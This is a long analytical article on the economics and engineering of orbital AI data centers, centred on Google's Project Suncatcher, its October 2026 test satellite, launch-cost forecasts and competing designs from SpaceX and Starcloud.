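In July 2026, Starship's 13th test flight carried 20 of the new Starlink V3 satellites, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*. The 14th, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and the first to deploy satellites there, according to Wall (2026) in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*. SpaceX let that ship come down in the Pacific after almost two orbits of Earth.

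The 15th flight, on 13 and 14 November, came closer to what the preprint assumes. The upper stage released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, circled Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. This was the first time a spacecraft had returned from orbit and been caught at its launch site, according to Marcia Smith (2026) in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*. The booster, the rocket's lower stage, detected that it was out of position and steered into the Gulf instead. SpaceX had caught three older boosters on earlier flights and flown two of them again (David 2026, *Starship Flight 15*). It has therefore recovered both stages, but never on the same orbital flight.

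Starship's payload is still well short of 200 tonnes. A Starlink V3 weighs about 2 tonnes, so the 26 on the November flight came to about 52 tonnes. If a Starship costs about $92 million, as the preprint's figures imply, and flies only once, launching 52 tonnes costs around $1,770 per kilogram, which is no cheaper than Falcon Heavy. SpaceX has so far used Starship to launch its own satellites, so there is no record yet of what outside customers pay for a regular flight.

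The number of flights is even further from the forecast. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists three launches in 2026 before the November one, which would make four for the year, while the learning curve needs an average of 180 a year. But if the number of flights doubled every year from 2026 on, SpaceX would pass a total of 1,800 flights in 2034. Even at 52 tonnes per flight, it would reach the required mass in 2036.

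The last years of such growth would require thousands of launches annually. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants to reach that scale from at least three sites, in Texas, Florida and Louisiana. In 2025 the company launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month, already close to 180 a year, with a smaller rocket that throws away its upper stage. A price of $200 by 2035 looks technically possible, but the schedule leaves little room for accidents or delays.

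### What it costs to launch a kilowatt

To compare orbit with Earth, the team calculates a launched power price, the launch cost per kilowatt of satellite power per year of satellite life:

launched power price = (launch price × mass) / (power × lifetime)

For a Starlink v2 mini at today's Falcon 9 price, this gives

(3,600 × 575) / (28 × 5) ≈ $14,800 per kilowatt per year

The preprint gives $14,700 because it rounds the power slightly less. At $200 per kilogram, the result falls to $810. The table also lists the other satellites the team examined.

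| Satellite | Mass per kW | Lifetime | At $3,600 per kg | At $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 21 kg | 5 years | $14,700 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 37 kg | 5 years | $26,600 | $1,470 |
| OneWeb | 188 kg | 5 years | $135,800 | $7,500 |
| Iridium | 430 kg | 12.5 years | $124,600 | $6,900 |

OneWeb and Iridium are communications satellites whose designers had no reason to maximize power. Starlink is the natural model for a data center satellite, but its low figure also makes it the most favorable comparison for Suncatcher.

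US data centers that can run AI pay between $0.06 and $0.25 per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and cooling and other overhead raise their consumption by 9 to 40 percent. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt. Starlink's $810 falls in the lower part of that range. At a launch price of $300 per kilogram, the slower case, Starlink's figure would be about $1,200, which is also within the range.

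The first version of the preprint included another argument for the same threshold. Studies of satellites that would beam solar power to Earth had suggested that they might become viable at a launch price of $500 per kilogram to a transfer orbit, on the way to a much higher one. Falcon Heavy can carry only about 40 percent as much to the transfer orbit as to low orbit, so $500 per kilogram to the transfer orbit corresponds to $200 to low orbit. The revision drops this argument. It was not very strong, because satellites that sell electricity have different costs and income from those that sell computing.

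### What the comparison leaves out

The price of electricity on Earth covers the power plant, its fuel, the transmission lines, the staff and the owner's profit. In orbit the satellite is the power plant, but the launched power price includes only the cost of launching it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues exclude chips because data centers on Earth and in orbit both need them, which is fair if chips last equally long in both places. They also exclude infrastructure on the grounds that it is distinct from power, but that is much harder to justify for the solar panels, which generate the power.

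The comparison also has a smaller mismatch in units. The team includes overhead in the price of electricity on Earth, which makes it a price per kilowatt that reaches the computers, but for the satellite it divides by all the power the panels produce when new. Losses and other equipment on board suggest that only 15 to 20 of the 28 kilowatts reach the chips and their servers, which would raise the $810 to between $1,150 and $1,530.

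Starlink satellites also carry no AI hardware. A Suncatcher satellite would need chips, shielding, larger radiators and spares, though it could do without most of Starlink's antennas. Turyshev estimates that the whole satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Doubling Starlink's ratio gives 41 kilograms per kilowatt, which falls within that range and is therefore a realistic figure to test.

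The next table does that and then adds other costs one at a time, always with launches at $200 per kilogram. The 8 percent interest rate reflects that Google would pay for a launch years before it had used all the power, whereas it pays for electricity as it uses it. Turyshev calculates that if 10 percent of satellites fail each year over a five-year mission, each unit of computing costs 1.27 times as much. The building cost of $500 per kilogram is an assumption, and a low one for a spacecraft.

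| Costs included | Price per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| Launch of a Starlink v2 mini | $810 |
| The same with twice the mass per kilowatt | $1,620 |
| And 8 percent interest over five years | $2,030 |
| And the loss of 10 percent of satellites a year | $2,580 |
| And $500 per kilogram to build the satellite | $9,000 |

The team's conclusion holds after the first three changes. The price stays within the range for electricity on Earth even when the mass is doubled and interest and losses are added. The conclusion fails once the cost of the satellite itself is included. Even at Starlink's original weight and with none of the other changes, the satellite would have to cost less than about $540 per kilogram, or $310,000 in total without its chips, for the price to stay below $3,000.

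A fair comparison must also include the building, cooling plant and electrical equipment of a data center on the ground, which the satellite replaces. Turyshev puts these at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Spread over 15 years at the same interest rate, that is about $1,200 to $4,700 a year, and electricity brings the total to between $1,700 and $7,700. The satellite, at $9,000, costs from about a sixth more to about five times as much.

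The comparison therefore depends heavily on the cost of building the satellites. If Google could build them for $200 per kilogram, the same as the launch price, the orbital figure would be about $5,200, lower than that for an expensive site on Earth. A cheap site would still cost less even if the satellites cost nothing to build, because launch, interest and losses alone come to more than $1,700.

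Turyshev reaches a similar result with a different method. He calculates how much a company can spend on building and launching a satellite before the total exceeds the cost of the facility the satellite replaces. For a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit is $250 per kilogram if the facility would have cost $10,000 per kilowatt, and $1,000 per kilogram if it would have cost $40,000. A Falcon 9 launch alone currently costs 3.4 to 13.5 times those limits. If launches cost $200 per kilogram, between $50 and $800 per kilogram would be left for building the satellite. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

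His test leaves out the cost of electricity on Earth, an omission that favors the ground, and the longer life of a building, an omission that favors orbit. But he seems right that once launches are cheap, Google's main problem is to build spacecraft at prices closer to those of consumer electronics than to those of the space industry.

### Estimates of the full cost

Several groups outside Google have tried to estimate the total cost. Elbert and colleagues find that over 20 years, including chips and replacement satellites, each megawatt costs $660 million to $750 million in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground, so orbit is now 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. Their estimate assumes that engineers have already solved the problems of cooling, repair and mass production.

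Launch accounts for only about a fifth of the estimated total cost of computing in orbit. Even with free launches, computing in orbit would cost roughly twice as much as computing on Earth.

Chips make up about half the cost of the orbital data center, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt. That is more than the entire cost of the data center on the ground, including its chips, so the orbital operator must be buying far more chips for the same output. A likely reason, according to Elbert and colleagues, is that a failure in orbit may mean retiring a whole satellite, along with every working chip on it.

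Their forecasts therefore depend heavily on how often satellites fail.

| Scenario | Satellite failure rate | Cost in orbit compared with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Launch cost down 67%, satellite weight down 50% | 30% | 1.8 times |
| The same | 20% | 1.6 times |
| The same | 10% | 1.5 times |
| Full Starship economics, larger satellites | 10% | 1.2 times |
| The same | 5% | 1.1 times |

The first three rows describe what Elbert and colleagues consider realistic within five to ten years. The launch price in those rows is about $500 per kilogram. They think it could eventually fall to $100, half of Google's target, but even then they don't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on Earth.

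Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) is more optimistic. The research firm estimates that everything except the computers costs about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, and attributes most of the difference to launch. It also cites guidance from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that its next generation of large systems will cost close to $100 per watt. Including the computers brings the totals to about $175 and $117, which lowers the ratio of orbital to ground costs from about 4.4 to 1.5, and more expensive chips would lower it further.

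That argument assumes that chips do as much work in orbit as on the ground. Expensive chips make launch a smaller share of the total cost, but they also make losing a satellite more expensive. If 10 percent of satellites fail each year, Turyshev's factor of 1.27 applies to the chips as well, adding $27 per watt to chips that cost $100 per watt. This is more than Futurum's entire estimate for the building, power and cooling on the ground.

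*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives the most favorable estimate of launch costs. At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion, far less than the $35 billion to $60 billion for a data center on Earth. This estimate relies on Musk's claim of 100 kilowatts per tonne. Using the paper's own figures for the Starlink V3, 100 kilowatts for 2 tonnes, would double the cost to $4 billion. Launching a gigawatt of Turyshev's heavier satellites would cost $7 billion to $12 billion, and the operator would have to pay for the launch again about every five years.

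The same paper estimates that electricity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $0.6 billion a year. Over five years that is $3 billion, or 5 to 8 percent of the cost of building and powering the data center, so the free sunlight that motivates Suncatcher would remove only a small part of the total cost. If the satellites cost even a tenth more than the facilities they replace, chips included, the saving is gone. This is the strongest economic argument against the project, and it holds even if launches become cheaper.

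### "Up to 100 times"

The least favorable cost estimate comes from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, who said in autumn 2026 that a data center in orbit could be up to 100 times as expensive as one on the ground. She was speaking at a conference held by the technology news site The Information, which published her remarks in *Google Energy Chief*. Her advice was to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial."

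The remark came a few weeks after Google launched its first test satellite. According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, the short seller Jim Chanos took it to mean a cost of $5 trillion per gigawatt. The investment site TIKR combined it with a statement by SpaceX's finance chief that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates. At 100 times the cost and the same rent, payback would take up to a century. Even at ten times the cost, it would take about a decade, twice the five-year lifespan that the preprint assumes for a Starlink satellite.

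Corio's figure is far above the independent estimates, and she gave it as an upper limit. Launch costs can't explain it if the satellites resemble Starlink's. Chanos's $5 trillion works out to $5,000 per watt, while launching a Starlink v2 mini costs about $74 per watt at today's prices. For launch alone to cost $5,000 per watt, a satellite would have to weigh about 1.4 tonnes per kilowatt.

The factor of 100 is more believable for small, specially built satellites. Google's prototype generates about one kilowatt, so the cost of designing, building and testing it is spread over very little computing. The factor could also refer to energy alone, which is Corio's field. At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, the preprint's launched power prices are 5 to 26 times the price of electricity on Earth for a Starlink v2 mini and 45 to 240 times for a OneWeb satellite, so a factor of 100 is well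 within the range.

On this reading, Corio and the Suncatcher team don't really contradict each other, because she was describing what a company would pay if it chose orbit now, while the preprint is about the mid-2030s. A drop from $3,600 to $200 per kilogram would cut launch costs 18-fold. If launch accounted for the whole difference in cost between orbit and Earth, a factor of 100 would shrink to about 6. Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, told NPR on the day of the launch that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years.

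*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* finds that training a leading AI model in orbit could cost more than 100 times as much as on Earth. This is a different claim from Corio's hundredfold cost. The extra cost comes from slow communication between satellites, since the paper assumes today's laser links. Suncatcher's much faster links would remove a large part of it. The paper is far more positive about answering queries on single satellites, where the links hardly matter.

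### Whether power, land and permits are scarcer than money

Supporters of orbital computing respond to these estimates by arguing that AI companies can afford expensive data centers but can't get permission and power for them quickly enough on Earth.

US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 325 to 580. Meeting that demand would take another 17 to 46 gigawatts of average supply, or 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts added each year. Turyshev thinks the main difficulty is delivering power to the right place on time, more than the total amount of energy, because grid connections, transmission lines and equipment all have long waits.

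Waiting to open a data center can cost more than building it. If new chips earn back their price in under a year, a company that waits two years for a grid connection gives up income worth more than twice what the chips cost. Paying 1.5 times as much to start two years earlier in orbit would then be a bargain, and even paying 2.5 to 3 times as much, as it would today, might be tolerable. This depends on chip rental prices staying that high, which is unlikely if everyone builds as fast as possible.

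Futurum expects computing in orbit to match the cost of off-grid data centers first, because those have to supply their own power. Data centers with a good grid connection would remain cheaper than orbit for most work. Of an estimated $3 trillion in spending on AI computing by 2030, Futurum considers orbit economically justified for about $1 trillion, including capacity that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection.

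Orbit probably would not be faster, however. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, one gigawatt of computing would weigh 40,000 tonnes. That would fill 200 Starships carrying 200 tonnes each, or about 770 carrying as much as the November flight did. SpaceX managed four flights between January and mid-November 2026. To supply the 17 to 46 gigawatts in Turyshev's projection, companies would have to launch 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. For the next several years, a company that moved to orbit would wait longer for rockets than it would have waited for a grid connection. Futurum itself expects launch capacity to stay scarce.

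Corio also disputes the premise. She believes the United States has enough power, TechRadar reports, and that the real bottlenecks are permits and the studies that utilities carry out before connecting a large customer. She blames much of the local opposition on less experienced developers. She said Google pays in advance for grid upgrades in more than nine states, posts bonds to restore the land, and no longer asks local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements. TechRadar notes that established companies such as Oracle have also met resistance, so these practices may not be enough to win local support. Still, they cost much less than a fleet of rockets, and a faster permit process would help every data center.

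Computing in orbit requires its own permits, for radio frequencies and launches, and makes a company dependent on a single supplier. Forethought notes that cheap orbital computing will probably depend on SpaceX, which has also owned an AI laboratory since it acquired xAI. Google would be buying launches from a competitor that wants the same rockets for its own data centers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has some protection because it owned about 6 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025 and would share in the profits if launch prices stayed high.

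Forecasts of how much computing will move to orbit reflect these limits. Forethought thinks it very unlikely, at first glance, that more than a tenth of new data center capacity will go to space in the next few years. The consultancy Bain & Company expects that orbital data centers could start to scale up in the early 2030s. Elbert and colleagues predict that orbital data centers will win 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040, even though they expect orbit to remain more expensive. They think customers will pay extra for some jobs, such as processing data collected in space or handling government records that must not pass through another country. They expect the largest share to come from work that can wait, such as generating videos in bulk or reviewing contracts. This last prediction is the least convincing, because a customer who can wait for an answer can usually also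 wait for the cheaper data center.

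## The test satellite launched in October 2026

Google's first Suncatcher satellite is about the size of a refrigerator, carries four TPUs and generates up to 1 kilowatt of power. Rojas reported that Beals called it "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. The goal is to keep it working for a year.

### One satellite first, then two

Google originally planned to start with two satellites in early 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's Project Suncatcher*. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* says Planet's contract is for two small satellites that launch in 2027 and use its new Owl platform with extended solar arrays. Google still plans to launch a pair that year, so the October satellite appears to be an addition to the original plan.

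Sending one satellite ahead is sensible. One is enough to test the chips and radiators, though not a laser link, and a failure would cost less than it would with two. The schedule limits how much Google can learn from it, however, because the team will have to settle the design of the next two satellites well before the first completes a year of operation in October 2027.

### Tests before the launch

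A week before liftoff, Beals (2026) described in *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* how the team was checking that the hardware could survive and how it planned to cool the chips. A rocket takes about 10 minutes to reach low orbit. According to Rojas, a satellite undergoes sustained acceleration of up to 10 g (ten times the force of gravity) on the way, and individual parts such as the TPUs can experience 50 to 100 g.

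Parts can shake harder than the satellite around them because of resonance. If the rocket shakes a circuit board at its natural frequency, the middle of the board moves much more than the frame holding its edges. With tenfold amplification, 5 to 10 g at the frame becomes 50 to 100 g at the chip. At 100 g, a half-kilogram heat sink pulls on its mountings as hard as a 50-kilogram weight at rest. The team shook the whole satellite along three axes because a part that is stiff in one direction may be loose in another.

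Google also tested the cooling system in a thermal-vacuum chamber, a tank that engineers pump empty and chill to imitate space. Weak points in the cooling show up quickly there. The chamber can't remove gravity, which helps or hinders the flow of liquid in a heat pipe depending on the pipe's slope. This limitation leaves only a small risk, because satellites have used heat pipes for decades.

### The launch, and a doubt about the orbit

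SpaceX launched the satellite on a Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October 2026. The flight, called Transporter-18, carried 129 other payloads.

The launch time suggests that the satellite is not in a dawn–dusk orbit, although Rojas writes that its solar panels will almost never be in shade. Wall (2026), in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*, gave the planned liftoff as 2:18 p.m. Eastern time, which in California was 11:18 a.m. by the clock and about 10:30 by the Sun. A rocket can enter a dawn–dusk orbit only when Earth's rotation carries the launch site under that orbit, near dawn and near dusk. A rocket that heads south from Vandenberg in midmorning enters an orbit that crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local time, some 60 degrees from the dawn–dusk plane. The satellite couldn't correct this later, because turning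 its orbit by 60 degrees would take a velocity change of about 7.5 kilometers per second, as much as its orbital speed.

In a 10 a.m. orbit, the satellite would spend about a third of each lap in Earth's shadow. This is consistent with a remark by Omar Sanseviero, who works on Google's Gemma models, that the AI model on board ran on stored solar energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*).

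A satellite on a shared launch has to accept the rocket's orbit, so this orbit was probably a deliberate compromise. It makes little difference to testing the chips. But if the launch time is a good guide to the orbit, the mission can't test operation in near-constant sunlight, which is the main reason for putting data centers in orbit.

### From a prompt to a haiku

Planet was responsible for getting the satellite running, and checking its systems took about three weeks. In the last week of October, during a pass over a ground station, engineers sent up a prompt asking for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU orbiting Earth. Gemma 4 was already on board, so the satellite needed only the prompt. It sent down the answer as it flew over Svalbard: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

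The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems. *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026) says the team also asked about conditions around the satellite. A language model can report only the readings that other software gives it, and engineers can get those from the satellite's ordinary data stream, so these reports are more a demonstration than a measurement.

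The haiku shows that at least one TPU survived the launch and can run a model in orbit. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the satellite was working normally.

### Why only one chip runs at a time

The satellite can run one TPU at a time, and only for short sessions. Reports differ on how long the sessions last and why they are limited. NPR reported 15 minutes and attributed the limit to heat. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the chips then shut down to cool off. TechCrunch reported about 20 minutes, a figure Stanciuc repeats, and attributed the limit to the 1-kilowatt power supply.

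Both explanations are probably right. Suppose each chip draws 300 watts and the server that manages them draws 200. Four chips alone would need 1,200 watts, more than the satellite generates. One chip and the server would need 500 watts. If the satellite is in shadow for a third of each orbit, its panels supply at most about 670 watts on average. The radio, steering equipment and heaters also need power, so running even one chip continuously would leave little to spare.

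Short sessions also allow a much smaller radiator. In 20 minutes, 500 watts of computing produces 600 kilojoules of heat, enough to warm 25 kilograms of aluminum by about 27 °C if none escaped. The satellite can absorb much of that heat in its own metal and radiate it over the rest of the orbit. With one 20-minute session per 98-minute orbit, the radiator has to shed an average of about 100 watts instead of 500. At 300 kelvins, with some heat arriving from outside, it would need about 0.5 square meters of radiating surface instead of 2.5.

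On that schedule, the satellite does as much computing as one chip running a fifth of the time. A full-size satellite with 64 chips running continuously would do more than 300 times as much, and a cluster of 81 such satellites about 25,000 times as much.

Most of this gap is a matter of size. Larger solar panels and radiators would let the same chips run all day, and engineers know how to build both. But the October satellite handles about half a kilowatt of computing heat in bursts, while a satellite with the power of a Starlink v2 mini would have to shed 28 kilowatts continuously. The mission can improve the team's estimates for the larger system, but it can't show that such a system would work or be light enough to launch cheaply.

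### What a year in orbit can measure

The mission's most valuable result would be a count of radiation errors under real conditions, including the heavier cosmic rays that the proton beam lacked. The short sessions seriously limit this count, because a chip makes no calculation errors while it is off. The table applies the revised error rates from the beam tests to three ways of running the chips, assuming the radiation level Google expects in the full design.

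| Use of the four chips | Silent errors per year | Uncorrectable memory errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| All four, continuously | 35 | 14 |
| One, for 20 minutes per lap | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| One, during every crossing of the South Atlantic Anomaly | 8 | 3 |

In the second case, even if the beam tests were exactly right, there is about a one-in-six chance of no silent errors in a year. A count of zero or two would therefore provide almost no information about the true rate.

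The last row again assumes that the crossings bring nine tenths of the radiation in a tenth of the time. Google could record over four times as many errors by scheduling its sessions during the crossings. Eight errors would still leave an uncertainty of about a third in either direction, so Google could detect a real rate five times the prediction but not one a quarter higher.

To find silent errors in the chips, the team would have to repeatedly run calculations with known answers and compare the results bit by bit. Reading text the chips generate, such as a haiku, would not show whether a multiplication went wrong.

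Temperature readings should be more informative, because every session produces them. How fast a chip warms shows how much heat the surrounding metal absorbs, and the temperature differences between chip, heat pipe and radiator show where heat flows poorly. The team could use these figures to calculate how large a radiator continuous operation would need.

The mission will provide less evidence about long-term wear. At the expected 150 rad a year, the chips will absorb less than a tenth of the dose at which the memory first showed irregularities in beam tests. Four chips are also too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all four last the year, the result will rule out only failure rates above about 53 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. Data center operators worry about much lower rates, of 6 to 12 percent.

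The satellite may be a better test of repeated heating and cooling. With one session per orbit, the hardware would warm up and cool down about 5,400 times in a year. A satellite in Suncatcher's planned orbit that paused its chips during eclipses would go through about 6,500 cycles in five years. If the temperature swings are similar and the team runs every session on the same chip, it would be encouraging to see the solder joints and the material between chip and cooler survive the year.

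A single satellite can't test the whole design. It has no other satellite to link to by laser or fly in formation with, and it doesn't have enough power to run all its chips at once. It also can't test a model split between two TPUs on the same satellite, which is how larger models run in data centers on the ground.

Google had published no error counts or chip temperatures from orbit by early December 2026. It may have had few errors to report, since even a chip that ran during every crossing of the anomaly would have had only about one silent error in the first six weeks.

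### How much of a first it was

Beals described the haiku as "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit." The claim appears to be true but narrow. TPUs are Google's own chips, so it excludes AI chips made by other companies. "Data center class" also excludes Google's much smaller Edge TPUs.

Without those qualifiers, the claim would be false. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a data center chip, into orbit in November 2025. An earlier Google model, Gemma 3, helped the YAM-9 satellite pick out areas of interest in April 2026, according to Human Progress' *a satellite just learned to find things on its own*. The October mission matters mainly to Google, which now knows that a chip it already mass-produces can survive a launch and work in space.

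### The pair planned for 2027

If the TPUs keep working, Google plans to launch two linked satellites in 2027. They will test laser links between satellites and generate more power than the first satellite, TechCrunch reported.

They will need the extra power because a link with 24 colors of light would use nearly half a kilowatt at each end for its transceivers alone, about half of what the October satellite generates. The extended solar arrays in Planet's contract should help, and might also let the chips run for longer than 20 minutes.

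The link's speed will be the easiest result to judge. At 100 gigabits per second, the pair would only match Starlink's existing lasers. At 800 gigabits per second, it would repeat the team's laboratory result under much harder conditions, with both ends moving. Only a rate near 10 terabits per second would confirm the link the Suncatcher design depends on.

A single 10-centimeter beam works at up to 5 kilometers, so the two satellites could test a fast link without flying close together. But that would leave out the hardest part of the formation, which is flying only 100 to 200 meters apart, as neighbors do in the 81-satellite example. A convincing demonstration would keep the two satellites that close for months, with their own software steering them.

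The best test of the whole idea would be to train a small model on both satellites at once and compare the speed with the same job on one satellite. If the link is fast enough, the chips should spend little time waiting for data. Even if the test succeeded, going from two satellites to a full cluster of 81 would be a large step.

Google has already signed a deal to launch Suncatcher satellites on a much larger rocket, New Glenn, from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, according to *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 19 November 2026). New Glenn's advertised capacity is 45 tonnes to low orbit, though it can carry less to an orbit like Suncatcher's. That is the weight of about 78 satellites like the Starlink v2 mini, nearly enough for the example cluster. Two small test satellites would use little of that capacity, so unless they share the rocket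 with other customers, Google is probably planning a bigger launch. The order also gives Google an alternative to SpaceX, although Blue Origin plans its own data center satellites.

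## How other companies' designs differ

Designs for data centers in orbit differ mainly in how closely the satellites have to work together. Google would spread one job across a tight cluster of satellites. SpaceX and the start-up Starcloud plan larger satellites that each do their own computing, and Cowboy Space also plans to keep each job on one satellite. In a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, Сизов describes Google as largely alone in planning links fast enough for satellites to share a job.

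| | Google | SpaceX | Starcloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one job runs | Across a cluster | Mainly on one satellite | On one satellite |
| Power per satellite | Undecided (28 kW in its cost comparison) | 120 kW on average | 200 kW |
| AI chips | Google's TPUs | Nvidia's at first | Nvidia's |
| Number proposed | 81 in the example cluster | Up to 1 million | 88,000 |
| First AI chips in orbit | October 2026 | Planned for 2027 | November 2025 |
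| Main next step | Two linked satellites in 2027 | Mass production from late 2027 | 200 kW satellites, once Starship is for hire |

### SpaceX: a server rack on every satellite

SpaceX calls its project Starmind and its first satellite design AI1. According to the project's web page, *Starmind*, AI1 is 20 meters tall and 70 meters wide when unfolded. It supplies its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Lasers carry the results to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which send them to the ground.

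TechSpot (2026) describes each AI1 as essentially one server rack, because Elon Musk compared its power to an Nvidia rack rated at 140 kilowatts. The comparison is roughly right in scale, though AI1 could not run that rack at full power all the time. The satellite accepts chips from any maker. The first one will carry a space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized machine with 72 AI chips, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026).

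SpaceX lists AI1 at 70 kilowatts per tonne, which implies a satellite of about 2 tonnes, or 14 to 18 kilograms per kilowatt. A Starlink v2 mini, which carries no AI hardware, weighs 21 kilograms per kilowatt, and Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt for a complete orbital data center. SpaceX knows more than anyone about building light satellites cheaply, but it has not yet flown an AI1, so its 70-kilowatt-per-tonne figure is still a target.

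In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio communications in the United States, for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Some of the orbits are sun-synchronous, like Suncatcher's, and others are tilted only 30 degrees from the equator.

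About half the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout would fly in the 30-degree orbits, where they would pass through Earth's shadow on every revolution. They would need large batteries or have to stop computing about a third of the time. SpaceX probably wants these orbits because, unlike dawn–dusk orbits, they cross busy regions at all hours.

The FCC approved SpaceX's plan on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the agency set some anyway (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The agency deferred part of the application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). The approved orbits reach 1,002 kilometers, about half the maximum height SpaceX requested (Szondy, *FCC greenlights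 SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

SpaceX's own timetable is much faster. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in September 2026 that the first satellites would launch in 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). Notebookcheck gives early 2027 for the first prototypes, while Open Magazine gives late 2027 for the first satellite with Nvidia's new chips. Both could be right if the prototypes carry other hardware. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes it will start producing thousands of satellites as soon as late 2027.

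SpaceX has been more cautious with investors. In January 2026 Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Three months later, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) described a filing in which SpaceX warned that the technology was unproven and could fail commercially. US law requires such warnings before a share sale, so they don't mean that SpaceX expects to fail. But they fit the evidence better than Musk's forecast does, since independent estimates put the cost of computing in orbit at 2.5 to 3 times the cost on Earth.

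### Whether SpaceX's satellites could share a job

In a technical attachment to its application, SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites "do not conduct proximity operations," meaning they don't deliberately fly near other spacecraft. Google's satellites would constantly fly near one another. To get a US license for a cluster, Google would have to explain to the FCC how it would keep the satellites from colliding.

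According to Сизов, TechCrunch thinks SpaceX's satellites will be too far apart to split processing efficiently. The sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) only partly supports this. It puts 11,131 satellites in a single sun-synchronous orbit a little over 700 kilometers up. That orbit is about 44,600 kilometers around, so evenly spaced neighbors would be 4 kilometers apart. In the 30-degree orbits, with 333 satellites each, they would be about 135 kilometers apart.

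Four kilometers is short enough for a fast link. That distance is within the 5-kilometer range of Google's single-beam design, and light covers it in 13 millionths of a second.

The arrangement of the satellites is a bigger obstacle. Each satellite has only two steady neighbors, one ahead and one behind. A group of 81 would form a line 320 kilometers long, and if each satellite linked only to its two neighbors, all traffic between the two halves of the line would cross a single link. In a nine-by-nine mesh, nine links would share that traffic.

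In SpaceX's layout, each satellite has others less than 2 kilometers above and below it, but they circle Earth at slightly different rates. They would drift past at nearly 3 meters per second, so the closest satellite in the next orbit up would change about every 24 minutes. A laser terminal could follow each one for a while and then switch to the next, but a training job needs connections that stay the same for weeks.

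SpaceX could link a few satellites in a row to handle an AI model too big for one, if it gave them lasers about 100 times faster than Starlink's. Notebookcheck reports that Musk has spoken of racks in orbit connected to one another by laser, but those links could be for ordinary network traffic.

SpaceX may rarely need fast links between satellites to answer queries. On the ground, each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip machine has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 21 terabytes. A satellite with that much memory could hold a trillion-parameter model, which takes up 2 terabytes, and still have plenty of room for users' conversations. A Suncatcher satellite with 64 Trillium chips would have only 2 terabytes, which the model would fill. With 64 of Google's newer Ironwood chips, which have 192 gigabytes each, it would have about 12 terabytes but draw more power. Google's need for these links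 depends partly on how small its satellites are and which chips they carry.

### Starcloud: from one huge structure to separate satellites

Starcloud originally proposed docking modules together rather than flying a swarm of separate satellites. Its 2024 white paper described a 5-gigawatt data center with a solar array about 4 kilometers on each side. That size is about right, because 16 square kilometers of panels that convert 22 percent of sunlight to electricity would yield 4.8 gigawatts.

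Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, has since put that plan off. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he said that the only reason to dock satellites together would be to train a large model. Training a leading model takes as much power as the largest data center on Earth, which he put at perhaps 300 megawatts. He expected the largest data center on the ground to have reached 3 gigawatts by the time Starcloud could assemble that much in orbit. He also thinks training will eventually make up less than 1 percent of AI work. He said Starcloud showed the giant structure so that people wouldn't claim training in space was impossible.

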